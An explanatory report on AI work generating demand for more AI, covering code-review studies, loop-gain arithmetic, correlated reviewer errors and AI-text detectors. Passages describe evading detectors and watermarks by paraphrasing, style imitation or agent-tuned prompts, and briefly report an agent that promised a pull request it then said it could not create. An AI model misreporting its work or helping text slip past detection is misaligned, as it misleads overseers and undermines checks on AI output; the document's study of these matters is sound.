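# AI Systems Creating Needs That Only Further AI Systems Can Meet

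## What does it mean for AI to create a need that only more AI can meet?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write computer code, articles, job applications and software attacks faster and in greater volume than people can easily check or answer. People often hand the checking and answering to other AI systems. The use of AI has then created a need for more AI, much as the spread of cars created a need for petrol stations. A stronger claim is that only more AI could meet such needs, and that the process might then continue with less and less human involvement.

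Software development offers an example. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each of them completed within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced what followed. A colleague normally reviews each proposed change, or pull request, before it goes into the shared code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The coding tools had worked as intended, but the shortage had moved from writing code to reviewing it. The company filled most of that gap with AI review tools.

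### Openings that earlier technologies create

The idea that technologies create needs for further technologies is older than today's AI. W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, set it out at length in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He uses the term *opportunity niche* for a need or opening that a new technology could profitably fill. Some niches come directly from what people want, such as warmth or quicker travel, but many exist only because an earlier technology does. *The Evolving Web of Future Wealth*, in *Scientific American*, gives the example of the television remote control, which nobody had any use for in 1910 because nobody had a television.

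Arthur's own example is the textile mill. Spinning and weaving machines replaced hand work in cottages and created an opening for the factory system, of which they were only one component. Factories needed labour, the labourers needed housing, and meeting those needs created others. Over a hundred years or more, this process produced the Victorian industrial economy. In Arthur's schematic version, technology A creates a need for arrangements B, technology C supplies them but creates needs D and E, and technologies F and G meet those. He warns that real chains are messier because every step branches. The factory alone needed a source of power, ropes and pulleys to carry it to the machines, a way to track materials, bookkeeping, management and delivery.

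Nothing in Arthur's theory implies that the remedy for a technology's side effects must be more of the same technology. In his story, many kinds of things filled the niches that technologies created. Textile machines, for example, created a need for houses and bookkeepers. So even if we treat code generators as technology A and AI reviewers as technology C, the claim that only more AI can meet the need is much narrower than Arthur's and requires its own evidence.

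Niches can also close. Arthur describes a computer experiment in which a program wired simple logic circuits together at random, saved any combination that met a need, and could then use it as a part in later circuits. When a better circuit displaced an older one, the parts that had served only the older one became useless too, sometimes in avalanches. A need that AI creates this year could disappear in the same way with next year's tools.

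The experiment also bears on where needs come from. In a *New Scientist* essay (2009), Arthur explains that the researchers gave the computer a wish-list of functions, such as adding numbers. The circuits then built on one another, but the criteria for what counted as useful always came from outside the program. The experiment is therefore good evidence that solutions can accumulate by themselves, but it leaves open whether needs can do the same.

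Arthur's most basic definition of a technology is a means to fulfil a human purpose. He writes that technology "creates itself out of itself", but in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from the book, he says this description holds if one takes human activity as given. He compares technology to a coral reef, which grows through the activities of small organisms, and denies that the growth implies any consciousness in technology or any scheme to use people. On episode 138 of *The Jim Rutt Show*, a podcast, he traced inventions back to needs that somebody felt. Engineers came up with the jet engine because piston engines worked badly in the thin air at 35,000 feet, and with radar because people in Britain and elsewhere were worried about fleets of bombers.

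Kevin Kelly, who helped start the magazine *Wired*, begins from desire, whereas Arthur mostly begins from technical requirements. In *Opportunities Before Efficiencies*, Kelly (1998) argues that each desire a technology satisfies becomes a platform from which people imagine the next one. Once people could fly, they wanted to eat while flying, fly faster than sound and watch television on board. Once they had the television, they wanted to choose the film. Kelly describes a loop in which "technology generates demand, and then supplies the technology to meet those demands", and he considers this loop the origin of progress. But in his account human imagination keeps the loop going, so it would stop if people no longer imagined new things to want.

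Kelly later made a bolder claim in a radio interview with *Marketplace* (2010) about his book *What Technology Wants*. He said that the solution to any problem from technology is more technology rather than less, just as the cure for a bad idea is a better idea. This is probably the closest precursor of the argument that only more AI can meet the needs AI creates. It is advice more than a finding, and the comparison with ideas gives it limited support, since people quite often drop a bad idea without replacing it. According to a review in *American Scientist* (2011), most historians of technology would object to the book's title, because they think technology has no wants and a tool is inert until people decide whether and how to use it.

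AI agents make that reply somewhat less convincing. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps with little or no human direction, so one agent's output can start another agent working without anyone deciding on that step. Somebody still decided to connect the two agents and pay for them.

### When the answer creates the next need

A *self-feeding loop* is a chain in which the output of AI systems creates work that goes to further AI systems, whose output creates more such work. One begins, for example, when an AI reviewer lists a dozen possible faults in an AI-written change, an AI coding tool rewrites the change to deal with them, and the new version needs its own review. If the reviewer instead approves the change and no further work follows, AI has created a need and met it, but there is no self-feeding loop.

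Three quite different obstacles, which are often confused in discussions of AI, could prevent people from doing some of this work themselves.

One kind of shortage comes from volume. Any of the available people could handle any single item, but there are too many items for the number of people. The reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study faced this shortage. More people or fewer items would fix it.

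Another is speed, when a response is needed sooner than a person can give it, as when a program attacks a computer network and does its damage in seconds. Hiring more analysts doesn't help, because it doesn't make any of them faster. Slowing things down helps if the defenders control the pace, but they may not.

The remaining obstacle is skill. The people available cannot judge whether the work is right, however many of them there are and however long they take. Here the claim that "only" more AI can meet the need is most likely to be literally true. Handing *verification* (checking that a piece of work is correct, safe or genuine) to a machine is also most awkward here, because the people who must decide whether to trust the machine's verdict cannot check the work themselves. They can instead test the checker on problems with known answers, or simplify the work until someone can follow it.

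### Fifty changes a day

To illustrate the volume problem, suppose a team's programmers submit 40 changes a day and its reviewers can check 50. Every change gets reviewed. Then the programmers start using AI, and submissions rise to 100 a day. The reviewers can still check only 50, so the backlog grows by 50 changes a day and reaches 500 after ten working days.

A change that arrives at that point must wait ten working days if the reviewers take changes in order. Ten days later, the wait is twenty days. A weekend of overtime would reduce the backlog, but changes would still arrive faster than the team could review them. The size of that gap also depends on how many changes the team submitted before it used AI. If AI had raised submissions from 40 to 50 a day, the same reviewers could just have coped, and nobody would have talked about a need for AI review.

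The team has four ways out:

- It can check less carefully. If reviewers spend half as long on each change, they get through 100 a day, and presumably miss more faults.
- It can practise *throttling*, which means limiting how much enters the system, by caps, fees, delays or refusals. A cap of 50 submissions a day would stop the backlog growing, and would also give up much of the extra output that AI had made possible.
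- It can hire. Twice as many equally good reviewers could check 100 changes a day.
- It can use machines, either to review half of the changes outright or to sort out the ones that most need a person's attention.

Real organisations mix these. The company that He and colleagues studied added reviewers, approved more changes without comment, and brought in AI review, all in the same period.

To say that *only* AI can meet the need is to say that the team cannot relax its checks, limit what comes in or hire. That is a strong claim, and sometimes it is close to literally true. A hospital that runs the software may be unable to accept more faults, and a company under attack cannot limit how many attacks it receives. More often, "cannot" means that an option costs too much or that a manager does not want it. A firm that refuses to cap submissions because it likes the extra output has an understandable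 reason for buying AI review, but it has made a choice that another firm might not make.

Growth makes hiring harder to defend as a lasting solution. If submissions double again to 200 a day, and then to 400, the team needs four times its original reviewing capacity and then eight times. One round of hiring can cover one jump, but repeated doubling will outgrow it unless somebody also limits the number of submissions. AI reviewers also cost money to run, and if they pass every doubtful case to a person, the human queue may start growing again.

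### How much work one piece of work sets off

How large a self-feeding loop could become depends on its *loop gain* (*g*), the amount of further AI work that one unit of AI work sets off. The unit might be an hour of computing or a dollar's worth of it, as long as it stays the same throughout.

Take an illustrative case. An AI tool does one unit of work in writing a change. The change leads to 0.2 units of AI review and 0.3 units of AI rewriting, so *g* is 0.5. If that 0.5 of a unit behaves like the original work, it sets off another 0.25, which sets off 0.125, and so on. The total *T*, counting the first unit, is

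*T* = 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *g* gives the same series without its opening 1. Subtracting that from the original leaves *T* − *gT* = 1, and therefore

*T* = 1/(1 − *g*), as long as *g* is below 1.

The total is 2 units when *g* is 0.5 and 10 units when *g* is 0.9. When *g* is 1, each round is as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. At 1.1, for example, the tenth round of follow-up work is about 2.6 times the size of the original work, and the chain grows until something limits it, such as a budget, a shortage of chips or a person who shuts the systems down.

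So a loop can be very wasteful without growing forever. At a gain of 0.9, nine-tenths of all the AI work exists because of other AI work, yet every chain still dies out. The total is also sensitive to small changes in *g* when *g* is close to 1. Raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.95, a difference that would be hard to measure in practice, doubles the total from 10 units to 20.

The formula assumes that *g* stays the same from round to round, which is surely too simple. A reviewer who rereads the same code will usually find fewer problems, so *g* should fall. In a contest, where each side's move gives the other a reason to respond, *g* might hold steady or rise. People can also stop the series early. If a team allows only two rounds of follow-up work, even a *g* of 1.1 yields only 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 = 3.31 units.

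We can learn very little about loop gain from rising AI use alone. Imagine a firm whose staff start 100 one-unit tasks a month, with *g* at 0.5, for a total of 200 units. Next year the monthly total is 400. The staff may now start 200 tasks because they find the tools useful, or they may still start 100 while *g* has risen to 0.75. The computing bill is the same in both cases, but the loop has grown stronger only in the second. To tell them apart, someone would have to trace which work led to which.

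### Three claims that need separate evidence

"AI creates needs that only more AI can meet" can therefore mean at least three things, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

It can mean that no alternative to AI would meet the need. Testing this means looking at what happens when people try the alternatives, including whether caps and fees hold, whether hiring keeps up, and whether lighter checks do noticeable harm. An organisation's purchase of AI to solve the problem is weak evidence, since it may have bought the cheapest of several solutions.

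A need that only more AI can meet can mean that people are excluded from the work. This might happen simply because someone decides it should, even where AI is far from the only option. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers want a person accountable at every step. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests in popular software projects that received any recorded review, about 59 percent had only agents as reviewers. But AI can also be indispensable in a process that people still run. If AI reads every change while people decide what counts as a fault, which changes deserve a second look and when to stop, people keep much of the control even though they no longer do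 the reading.

It can also mean that growth in AI stops depending on human demand. This is one of the fears behind the idea of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on people less. Arthur and Kelly both describe technologies that generate needs, but in both accounts a human purpose starts the chain. The claim about AI is that this purpose could matter less and less to how much work follows. A high loop gain would be some evidence for this, though at any gain below 1 the total amount of work still rises and falls with the number of tasks that people begin. Stronger evidence would be AI work that kept growing while people asked for no more than before and got nothing extra that they wanted.

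## Does code written by AI have to be reviewed by AI?

In code review, a colleague comments on particular lines of a pull request, the author revises them, and the colleague approves or rejects the result. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces the practice to formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s and lists four goals for it, drawn from studies at Microsoft and Google: finding defects before users do, holding code to agreed standards, sharing knowledge among colleagues, and keeping the team aware of how its code is changing.

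A good enough machine could take over finding defects and enforcing standards. Review also maintains people's knowledge and awareness of the code, which is harder to hand over because both decline if nobody reads the code.

Human review is also worse at finding bugs than outsiders might assume. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues (2015), who concluded that reviews there rarely caught deep logic errors and mainly helped with maintainability and shared knowledge. An AI reviewer may therefore not have to be very good at finding bugs to match the person it replaces, but it could still leave out much of what that person contributed.

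### What happened when one company doubled its output

The best-documented case so far is probably the company that He and colleagues studied, where pull requests outgrew the supply of reviewers. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells software to other businesses and set no budget for its engineers' use of AI coding tools.

He and colleagues used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design because early adopters of AI had already been submitting far more pull requests than their coworkers, which would have made a simple comparison of users and non-users misleading. For each developer, they took the change in monthly pull requests after that person began using AI and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while the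 coworkers go from 20 to 22, four of the six extra pull requests are attributed to AI and the other two to whatever was affecting everybody. The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months.

By this method, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and kept rising with further use. The main estimate for April 2026 is 1.46 times the earlier output. The raw average rose more, from 21.2 pull requests per developer per month to 44.3. By then, about 90 percent of the company's pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

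The figures on review are weaker evidence about causes, since they are company-wide trends with no comparison group:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

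The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell, but the total had roughly tripled since early 2025. If the starting shares in the table hold for that period, the number reviewed by a person more than doubled, and the number that drew a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds. The pool of reviewers grew almost as fast as the number of commented pull requests, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The rest of the growth was in pull requests that people approved without comment or that machines handled.

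Changes sent for careful review also took longer. Among changes that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because it sent fewer changes for careful review.

The available measures of quality barely moved. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. After an AI-authored change, the developer responsible was slightly more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also more likely, by almost the same margin, to open a new feature there. This suggests that developers were doing more work overall, rather than that the AI-authored changes were worse.

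AI review may have adequately replaced the missing human comments, or those comments may never have prevented many reversals, as one would expect from the Microsoft research. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing AI-written code that received AI review with similar code that received none.

He and colleagues list other reasons for caution. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and the estimated gain varies considerably with the statistical method. The company decided which changes to label as AI-authored and may have chosen safer ones. Counting reversals and quick fixes also misses outages, defects that surface much later, and code that has become harder to change. The company was also enthusiastic, with generous budgets and many new repositories, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average. The study is decent evidence against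 a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out slower damage.

### A team of agents for each change

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding tool Claude Code, ran into the same bottleneck in its own engineering. In March 2026, it released a research preview of Code Review, a product to address the problem. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several AI agents search each new pull request for bugs in parallel. Agents then check the suspected bugs to filter out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The author receives one summary comment and notes on the relevant lines. Large or complicated changes get more agents, and an average review takes about 20 minutes.

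The company reports that code output per engineer had grown by 200 percent in a year, and that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after it began using the system. Reviews found issues in 84 percent of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31 percent of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. In one case the system flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken the login checks of a live service, and the engineer later said they would have missed the problem.

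These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The rise from 16 to 54 percent measures comments, not prevented bugs. Anthropic also says engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of findings as incorrect, but engineers may well ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

Anthropic's reviews cost $15 to $25 each on average. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the average developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026 and used $856 worth of Claude Code. Reviewing all of those pull requests at Anthropic's price would cost between about $665 and $1,108, so the company would spend roughly as much on checking code as on writing it. The comparison is rough because the price and the pull requests come from different settings. Similar spending also doesn't imply a loop gain of 1, because a review leads to further AI work only if the code then needs rewriting.

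At launch, Code Review did not approve changes, and Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". But He and colleagues studied a company that, late in the study, let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

### Is human review of AI code a dead end?

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, would stop requiring human sign-off for most changes. He argues that having agents write code while people review all of it is a dead end. A person reading hundreds of plausible lines will struggle to notice subtle errors in what the code does, so reviewers end up approving changes without really checking them. Agents also produce more and more code while the time available for review stays about the same, so the backlog grows and reviewers rush.

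In his scheme, an independent agent would review each change, and its approval would be enough for routine features, fixes and updates. People would step in when an agent reported uncertainty, or when a change was high-risk, architecturally new or in a regulated area where a named person must answer for it. The title of his paper therefore overstates his proposal. The paper is a position statement that draws on earlier research and contains no new data.

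The argument about volume fits what He and colleagues found, but the rubber-stamp argument fits less well. Silent approvals increased, but AI-authored changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they were no less likely to get a human review. Reviewers seem to have examined AI-written code at least as carefully as other code, but to have had too little time for either.

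People may well overlook subtle errors in AI-written code because the code looks right, but it doesn't follow that a model would notice them. Monperrus answers that agents can trace data through a whole program and run its tests, which a person reading a screen cannot do. Agents can do this, but mostly they don't. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that review agents spent 75 percent of their steps reading and searching, and only 8 percent running code.

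Current evidence suggests that agent reviews are neither instantaneous nor deterministic, although Monperrus describes them as both. Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average. In a small single-author experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the same AI reviewer checked the same material three times. The material contained 150 planted errors and, by an automatic scorer's count, the reviewer found 56 in one run, 37 in another and 29 in the third.

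### How good AI reviewers are in practice

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of human and AI reviewers on public projects, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5 percent of the code suggestions from human reviewers, but only 16.6 percent of those from AI reviewers.

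However, the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, while the human reviewers made 25,673. Multiplying these by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people, which leaves some 73,000 AI suggestions that developers did not adopt. Developers seem to have ignored many of those, since 85 to 87 percent of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment.

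Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of the rejected suggestions to find out why they failed. Of these, 28.7 percent were wrong or would have broken the code. For another 24 percent, the developer fixed the issue differently, so the AI reviewer had probably found a real problem. The adoption rate therefore understates how useful the comments were. It also reflects that human reviewers can often withhold approval until the author gives in, while most AI reviewers can't.

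The AI suggestions that developers adopted made the code slightly more complex. Cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure that counts the independent paths through a piece of code, rose by an average of 0.044 per adopted AI suggestion and fell by 0.063 per adopted human one. AI suggestions also added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. Each effect is tiny, and it is unclear whether they become significant over thousands of changes.

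AI and human reviewers also comment on different things. More than 95 percent of the AI comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. Among human comments on human-written code, 31 percent were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something. Teams keep track of their own code partly through such questions, so this is weak support for Monperrus's claim that agents can already serve every goal of review. He proposes that agents write explanations on demand instead, and concedes that informal exchange between colleagues would suffer.

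Almost all of this evidence concerns AI reviewing people. Of the 155,397 conversations that AI reviewers started, only 928 were about changes from agents' accounts, although some of the "human" changes surely contained AI-written code too. When people reviewed agents' code, the conversations ran 11.8 percent longer than when they reviewed each other's. In one, the agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it could not create one when the reviewer asked where it was. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that people who comment on agents' changes are often steering the agent rather than judging its work independently.

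Studies of agent-written pull requests also disagree. Many use the same public dataset, yet *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists opposite results on whether agents' changes are larger, whether projects accept them more readily and whether they take more effort to review. The answers depend on which agents and projects a study includes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that 61 percent of agents' pull requests in popular projects have no recorded review, so any study of review comments in those projects covers only a minority of agents' pull requests.

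False alarms matter particularly in self-feeding loops. A person can ignore a mistaken review comment, but a coding agent told to resolve every comment may rewrite sound code and keep the loop going for no benefit. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), language models tend to find fault with correct code, and more elaborate instructions can make this worse. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested AI reviewers over several rounds of revision and found that they sometimes reported already fixed defects as new.

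The newest evidence is more favourable to AI reviewers. Yang and colleagues, who mostly work at Microsoft, built a test from 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 public projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the change went into the shared code, and people found the rest later. The researchers showed each AI reviewer the change as it stood at the time, without mentioning the bug, and counted a success if the bug was among the reviewer's five top-ranked findings.

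The best system, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. A review cost about $3, far less than one from Anthropic's product. The system's combined score was 71.9 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for the model that Anthropic had released about five months earlier, in February 2026. The low adoption that Zhong and colleagues saw in 2025 may therefore be partly out of date.

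The 64.2 percent is impressive because human review had let all of those bugs through. The same paper's figure of 50 percent for human reviewers alone doesn't measure how many bugs they usually catch, because it results from drawing half of the bugs from each source. The test also doesn't count false alarms, and it includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

Detection fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories, which the models could not have seen in training. More of the bugs in these tasks required knowledge of the wider project, though this explained only about a fifth of the drop. Large and mixed changes were harder for the AI reviewers everywhere. People were better than agents at spotting maintainability problems but worse at spotting severe bugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that a project can do without human reviewers only for narrow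 changes where a mistake would do little harm.

People eventually found every bug in that test, so it is no evidence that checking AI-written code is beyond human skill. Most of the code was probably written by humans anyway. When there is too much code for human reviewers to keep up with, as at He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers are a cheap and quickly improving remedy. A lower output target would also have eased the problem there, so AI review is convenient for this kind of code but not strictly necessary.

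### When the writer and the reviewer miss the same bugs

AI review is less useful if the reviewer misses the same errors the writer makes, a problem that *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) raises as a hypothesis. Two models from one family share much of their training, so they are likely to share blind spots. If nobody has written down what the code is supposed to do, the reviewer has only the code to go by, so it can check whether the code is consistent but not whether it does what its users wanted.

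Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 30 percent of bugs. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If they always miss the same bugs, both will miss 30 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, let *m* be the share that each one misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Then

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

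At a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 19.5 percent. The second reviewer still helps, but only about half as much as an independent one would.

There is good reason to expect some correlation between different models' errors. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models, tested largely on multiple-choice questions. On one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

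When agents review code written by agents, they are also usually reviewing their own work, at least in Zhong and colleagues' data. The same agent wrote and reviewed the code in 94 percent of the 928 conversations that included such a review.

Monperrus accepts that writers and reviewers from the same model family may share blind spots. He would use specialised reviewers for security. To guard against missed defects in general, he recommends several independent agents, possibly running on different models, all of which must approve a change before it goes through.

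Song's experiment is one of the few direct tests of whether using a different model as a reviewer helps catch errors. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, produced ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and each contained five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model together found 42.7 percent of the errors. A review by a fresh Claude session and one by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, together found 56.7 percent.

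Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, at about 52 percent against 57 on the items where a comparison was possible, and the difference was within the range of chance. The apparent advantage of mixing models may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside model, did no better than the model that had written the material.

Even the mixed pair tended to miss the same errors. Out of 150 errors, the same-model review found 56 and the GPT-5.4 review found 64. 65 errors were missed by both, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent, giving a correlation of about 0.31. Some of this correlation may not come from shared training, since an error that is hard for one reviewer to find is often hard for any reviewer.

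The model that had written the ten programs scored slightly higher on them than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, which goes against the worry about shared blind spots. But the experiment used deliberately planted errors, and the worry is about mistakes a model makes because it doesn't know better. Song also could not check the same-model results against the original outputs, and nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand.

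Yang and colleagues ran a larger test of several reviewers together, starting from a single review by the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are the shares of known bugs that appeared among the top five findings:

| Set-up | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that slipped past them |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Three reviews by the same model, merged | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 66.8% | 52.8% |
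| One review with instructions to be more thorough | 71.3% | 54.0% |

Three AI reviewers cost about three and a half times as much as one and found only slightly more problems, and using different models didn't help further. Telling a single reviewer to be more comprehensive worked better and cost slightly less than the ordinary review. These results are fairly discouraging for panels of AI reviewers. But they don't directly test whether an AI reviewer misses the same problems as the AI that wrote the code, because many of the code changes predate coding agents.

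Requiring every reviewer to agree adds protection, but it also blocks sound changes more often. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10 percent of sound changes, independently of one another, 27 percent of sound changes will draw at least one objection (1 − 0.9³). If each objection sends a coding agent back to work, the requirement also raises the loop gain.

More reviewers help even less when they all rely on the same misleading evidence. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks came from Selenium, a tool for testing websites. The change contained a faulty condition, but a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was meant to do. Every model accepted the faulty code. The bug was in the test because a person had found it.

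## Does AI-generated content call for AI detectors, and do they work?

Whether AI wrote a text matters a great deal in some settings and very little in others. A teacher who sets an essay wants the student to practise writing, so an essay by a language model defeats the purpose even if it is good. A shop mostly wants to know whether its reviewers bought the product, and people wrote fake reviews long before language models existed. A *detector* is a system that estimates whether AI produced a text, image, recording or video. Such an estimate is fairly directly useful to the teacher but only partly tells the shop what it wants to know.

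Jabarian and Imas (2025) argue in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that machines must detect AI-generated text because there is too much writing for people to screen. They accept, however, that people with experience of AI can recognise its writing.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a detector can look up the probability of each word that the writer actually used. *Perplexity* summarises these probabilities. For a text of *L* words with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

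log perplexity = −(1/*L*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L).

A text's perplexity is 2 if every word has a probability of one half, and 10 if every word has a probability of one tenth. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate words to which models assign a high probability.

An unusual topic can make this test miss AI-written text. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, give the example of a model asked to write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together, so the text has high perplexity, and two detectors failed to recognise it as AI-written. A method called Binoculars corrects for this by dividing the log perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to a second model. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low for AI-written text.

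To build a trained classifier, developers collect human writing, usually from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and have language models write a matching version of each text. They then train a neural network to distinguish the human texts from the AI versions. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way, and its makers repeatedly retrain it on texts that are hard for it to classify.

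A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that the generator puts into its own output. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular scheme in which a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word, and the model favours green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green words in a text of 200, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance. If someone rewrites the text and the count falls to 110, little evidence of the watermark remains, because chance alone would produce a count that high nearly one time in ten.

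On one set of news articles, this scheme caught 99.8 percent of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human ones. But it works only if the company behind the model takes part, and anyone who wants to avoid it can use a model without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that repeated automatic paraphrasing could cut detection of watermarked text from 99.3 to 9.7 percent. They also showed that an attacker could learn enough about the pattern to write text by hand that the detector would attribute to the model. Their experiments used small models that are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current watermarks.

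### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

Commercial detectors are now very good at recognising ordinary AI writing. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on AI versions from four models of 2024 and 2025. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai also did well, but were unreliable on passages under 50 words and on text that had been through a rewriting tool. An older open-source detector, trained on GPT-2 output, was far worse. It flagged up to 78 percent of the human text in some genres as AI, according to BFI's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

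Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products on text from newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also used human passages of about 500 words from before 2022. Some of the AI passages came from a short, plain request. Others came from a request to imitate a particular author's style, with five samples of that author's work included.

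| Detector | Human passages flagged, of 495 | Plain AI passages missed, of 297 | Imitations missed, of 297 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

Imitating an author takes no technical skill, yet it got 10 to 18 percent of the AI passages past the detectors. Scientific writing was the hardest genre, and each detector missed about a quarter of the imitations in it. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10 to 6 percent.

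Detectors do best when the test texts resemble their training texts. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the winning team got a perfect score, but its training and test texts came from one collection of *New York Times* articles and the same six models. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) likewise found in *Hitting a Moving Target* that a detector can exceed 99 percent accuracy on texts like those it learned from. They also examined how detectors perform when the texts change.

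A new model can be enough to make a detector unreliable. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it write scientific abstracts, and the detector Pangram labelled only 34 percent of them as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram did much better after an update in May. The company behind it reported that it caught 99.5 percent of GPT-5.4's writing, and it is unclear why the results differ. The abstracts may have been too short or too different from the company's test material.

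Rewriting reduced detection more. Ren and colleagues had a coding agent search for instructions that would make a language model's text pass as human, and Pangram's detection rate on scientific abstracts fell from 96 to 27 percent. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram holds up well against a commercial rewriting tool. The two findings are compatible because that tool was a general product, while the agent tailored its instructions to one detector and one kind of text.

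Human writing changes too, which can make detectors less accurate. Ren and colleagues trained a simple detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones that people had certainly written. It wrongly flagged 14 percent of sentences from 2010 as AI-generated, and 27 percent of those from 2020. Detector developers can generate new AI text whenever a model comes out, but they can no longer be sure that recent text from the internet was written by a person. They may have to pay people to write under supervision.

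Thorat and Caines report a particularly bad case of detection failing on unfamiliar text. They trained two kinds of classifier on the same collection, and the two scored about the same on student essays from that collection. On essays from elsewhere, both caught about 85 percent of AI texts, but one wrongly flagged 91 percent of human essays and the other less than 1 percent. A school could not have told from the first test which classifier to avoid.

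### How many accusations would be wrong

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when most writers are honest. In the table, Originality.ai flagged 19 of 495 human passages (3.8 percent) and nearly all the plainly prompted AI ones. If a university checked 10,000 essays at those rates, and AI had written 500 of them, the detector would correctly flag about 498 of the AI essays and wrongly flag about 365 of the 9,500 human ones. About 42 percent of the flagged students would be innocent.

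The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common AI writing is, even when the detector's accuracy stays the same. If AI wrote only 100 of the 10,000 essays, about 79 percent of the flags are wrong. If it wrote half of them, fewer than 4 percent are.

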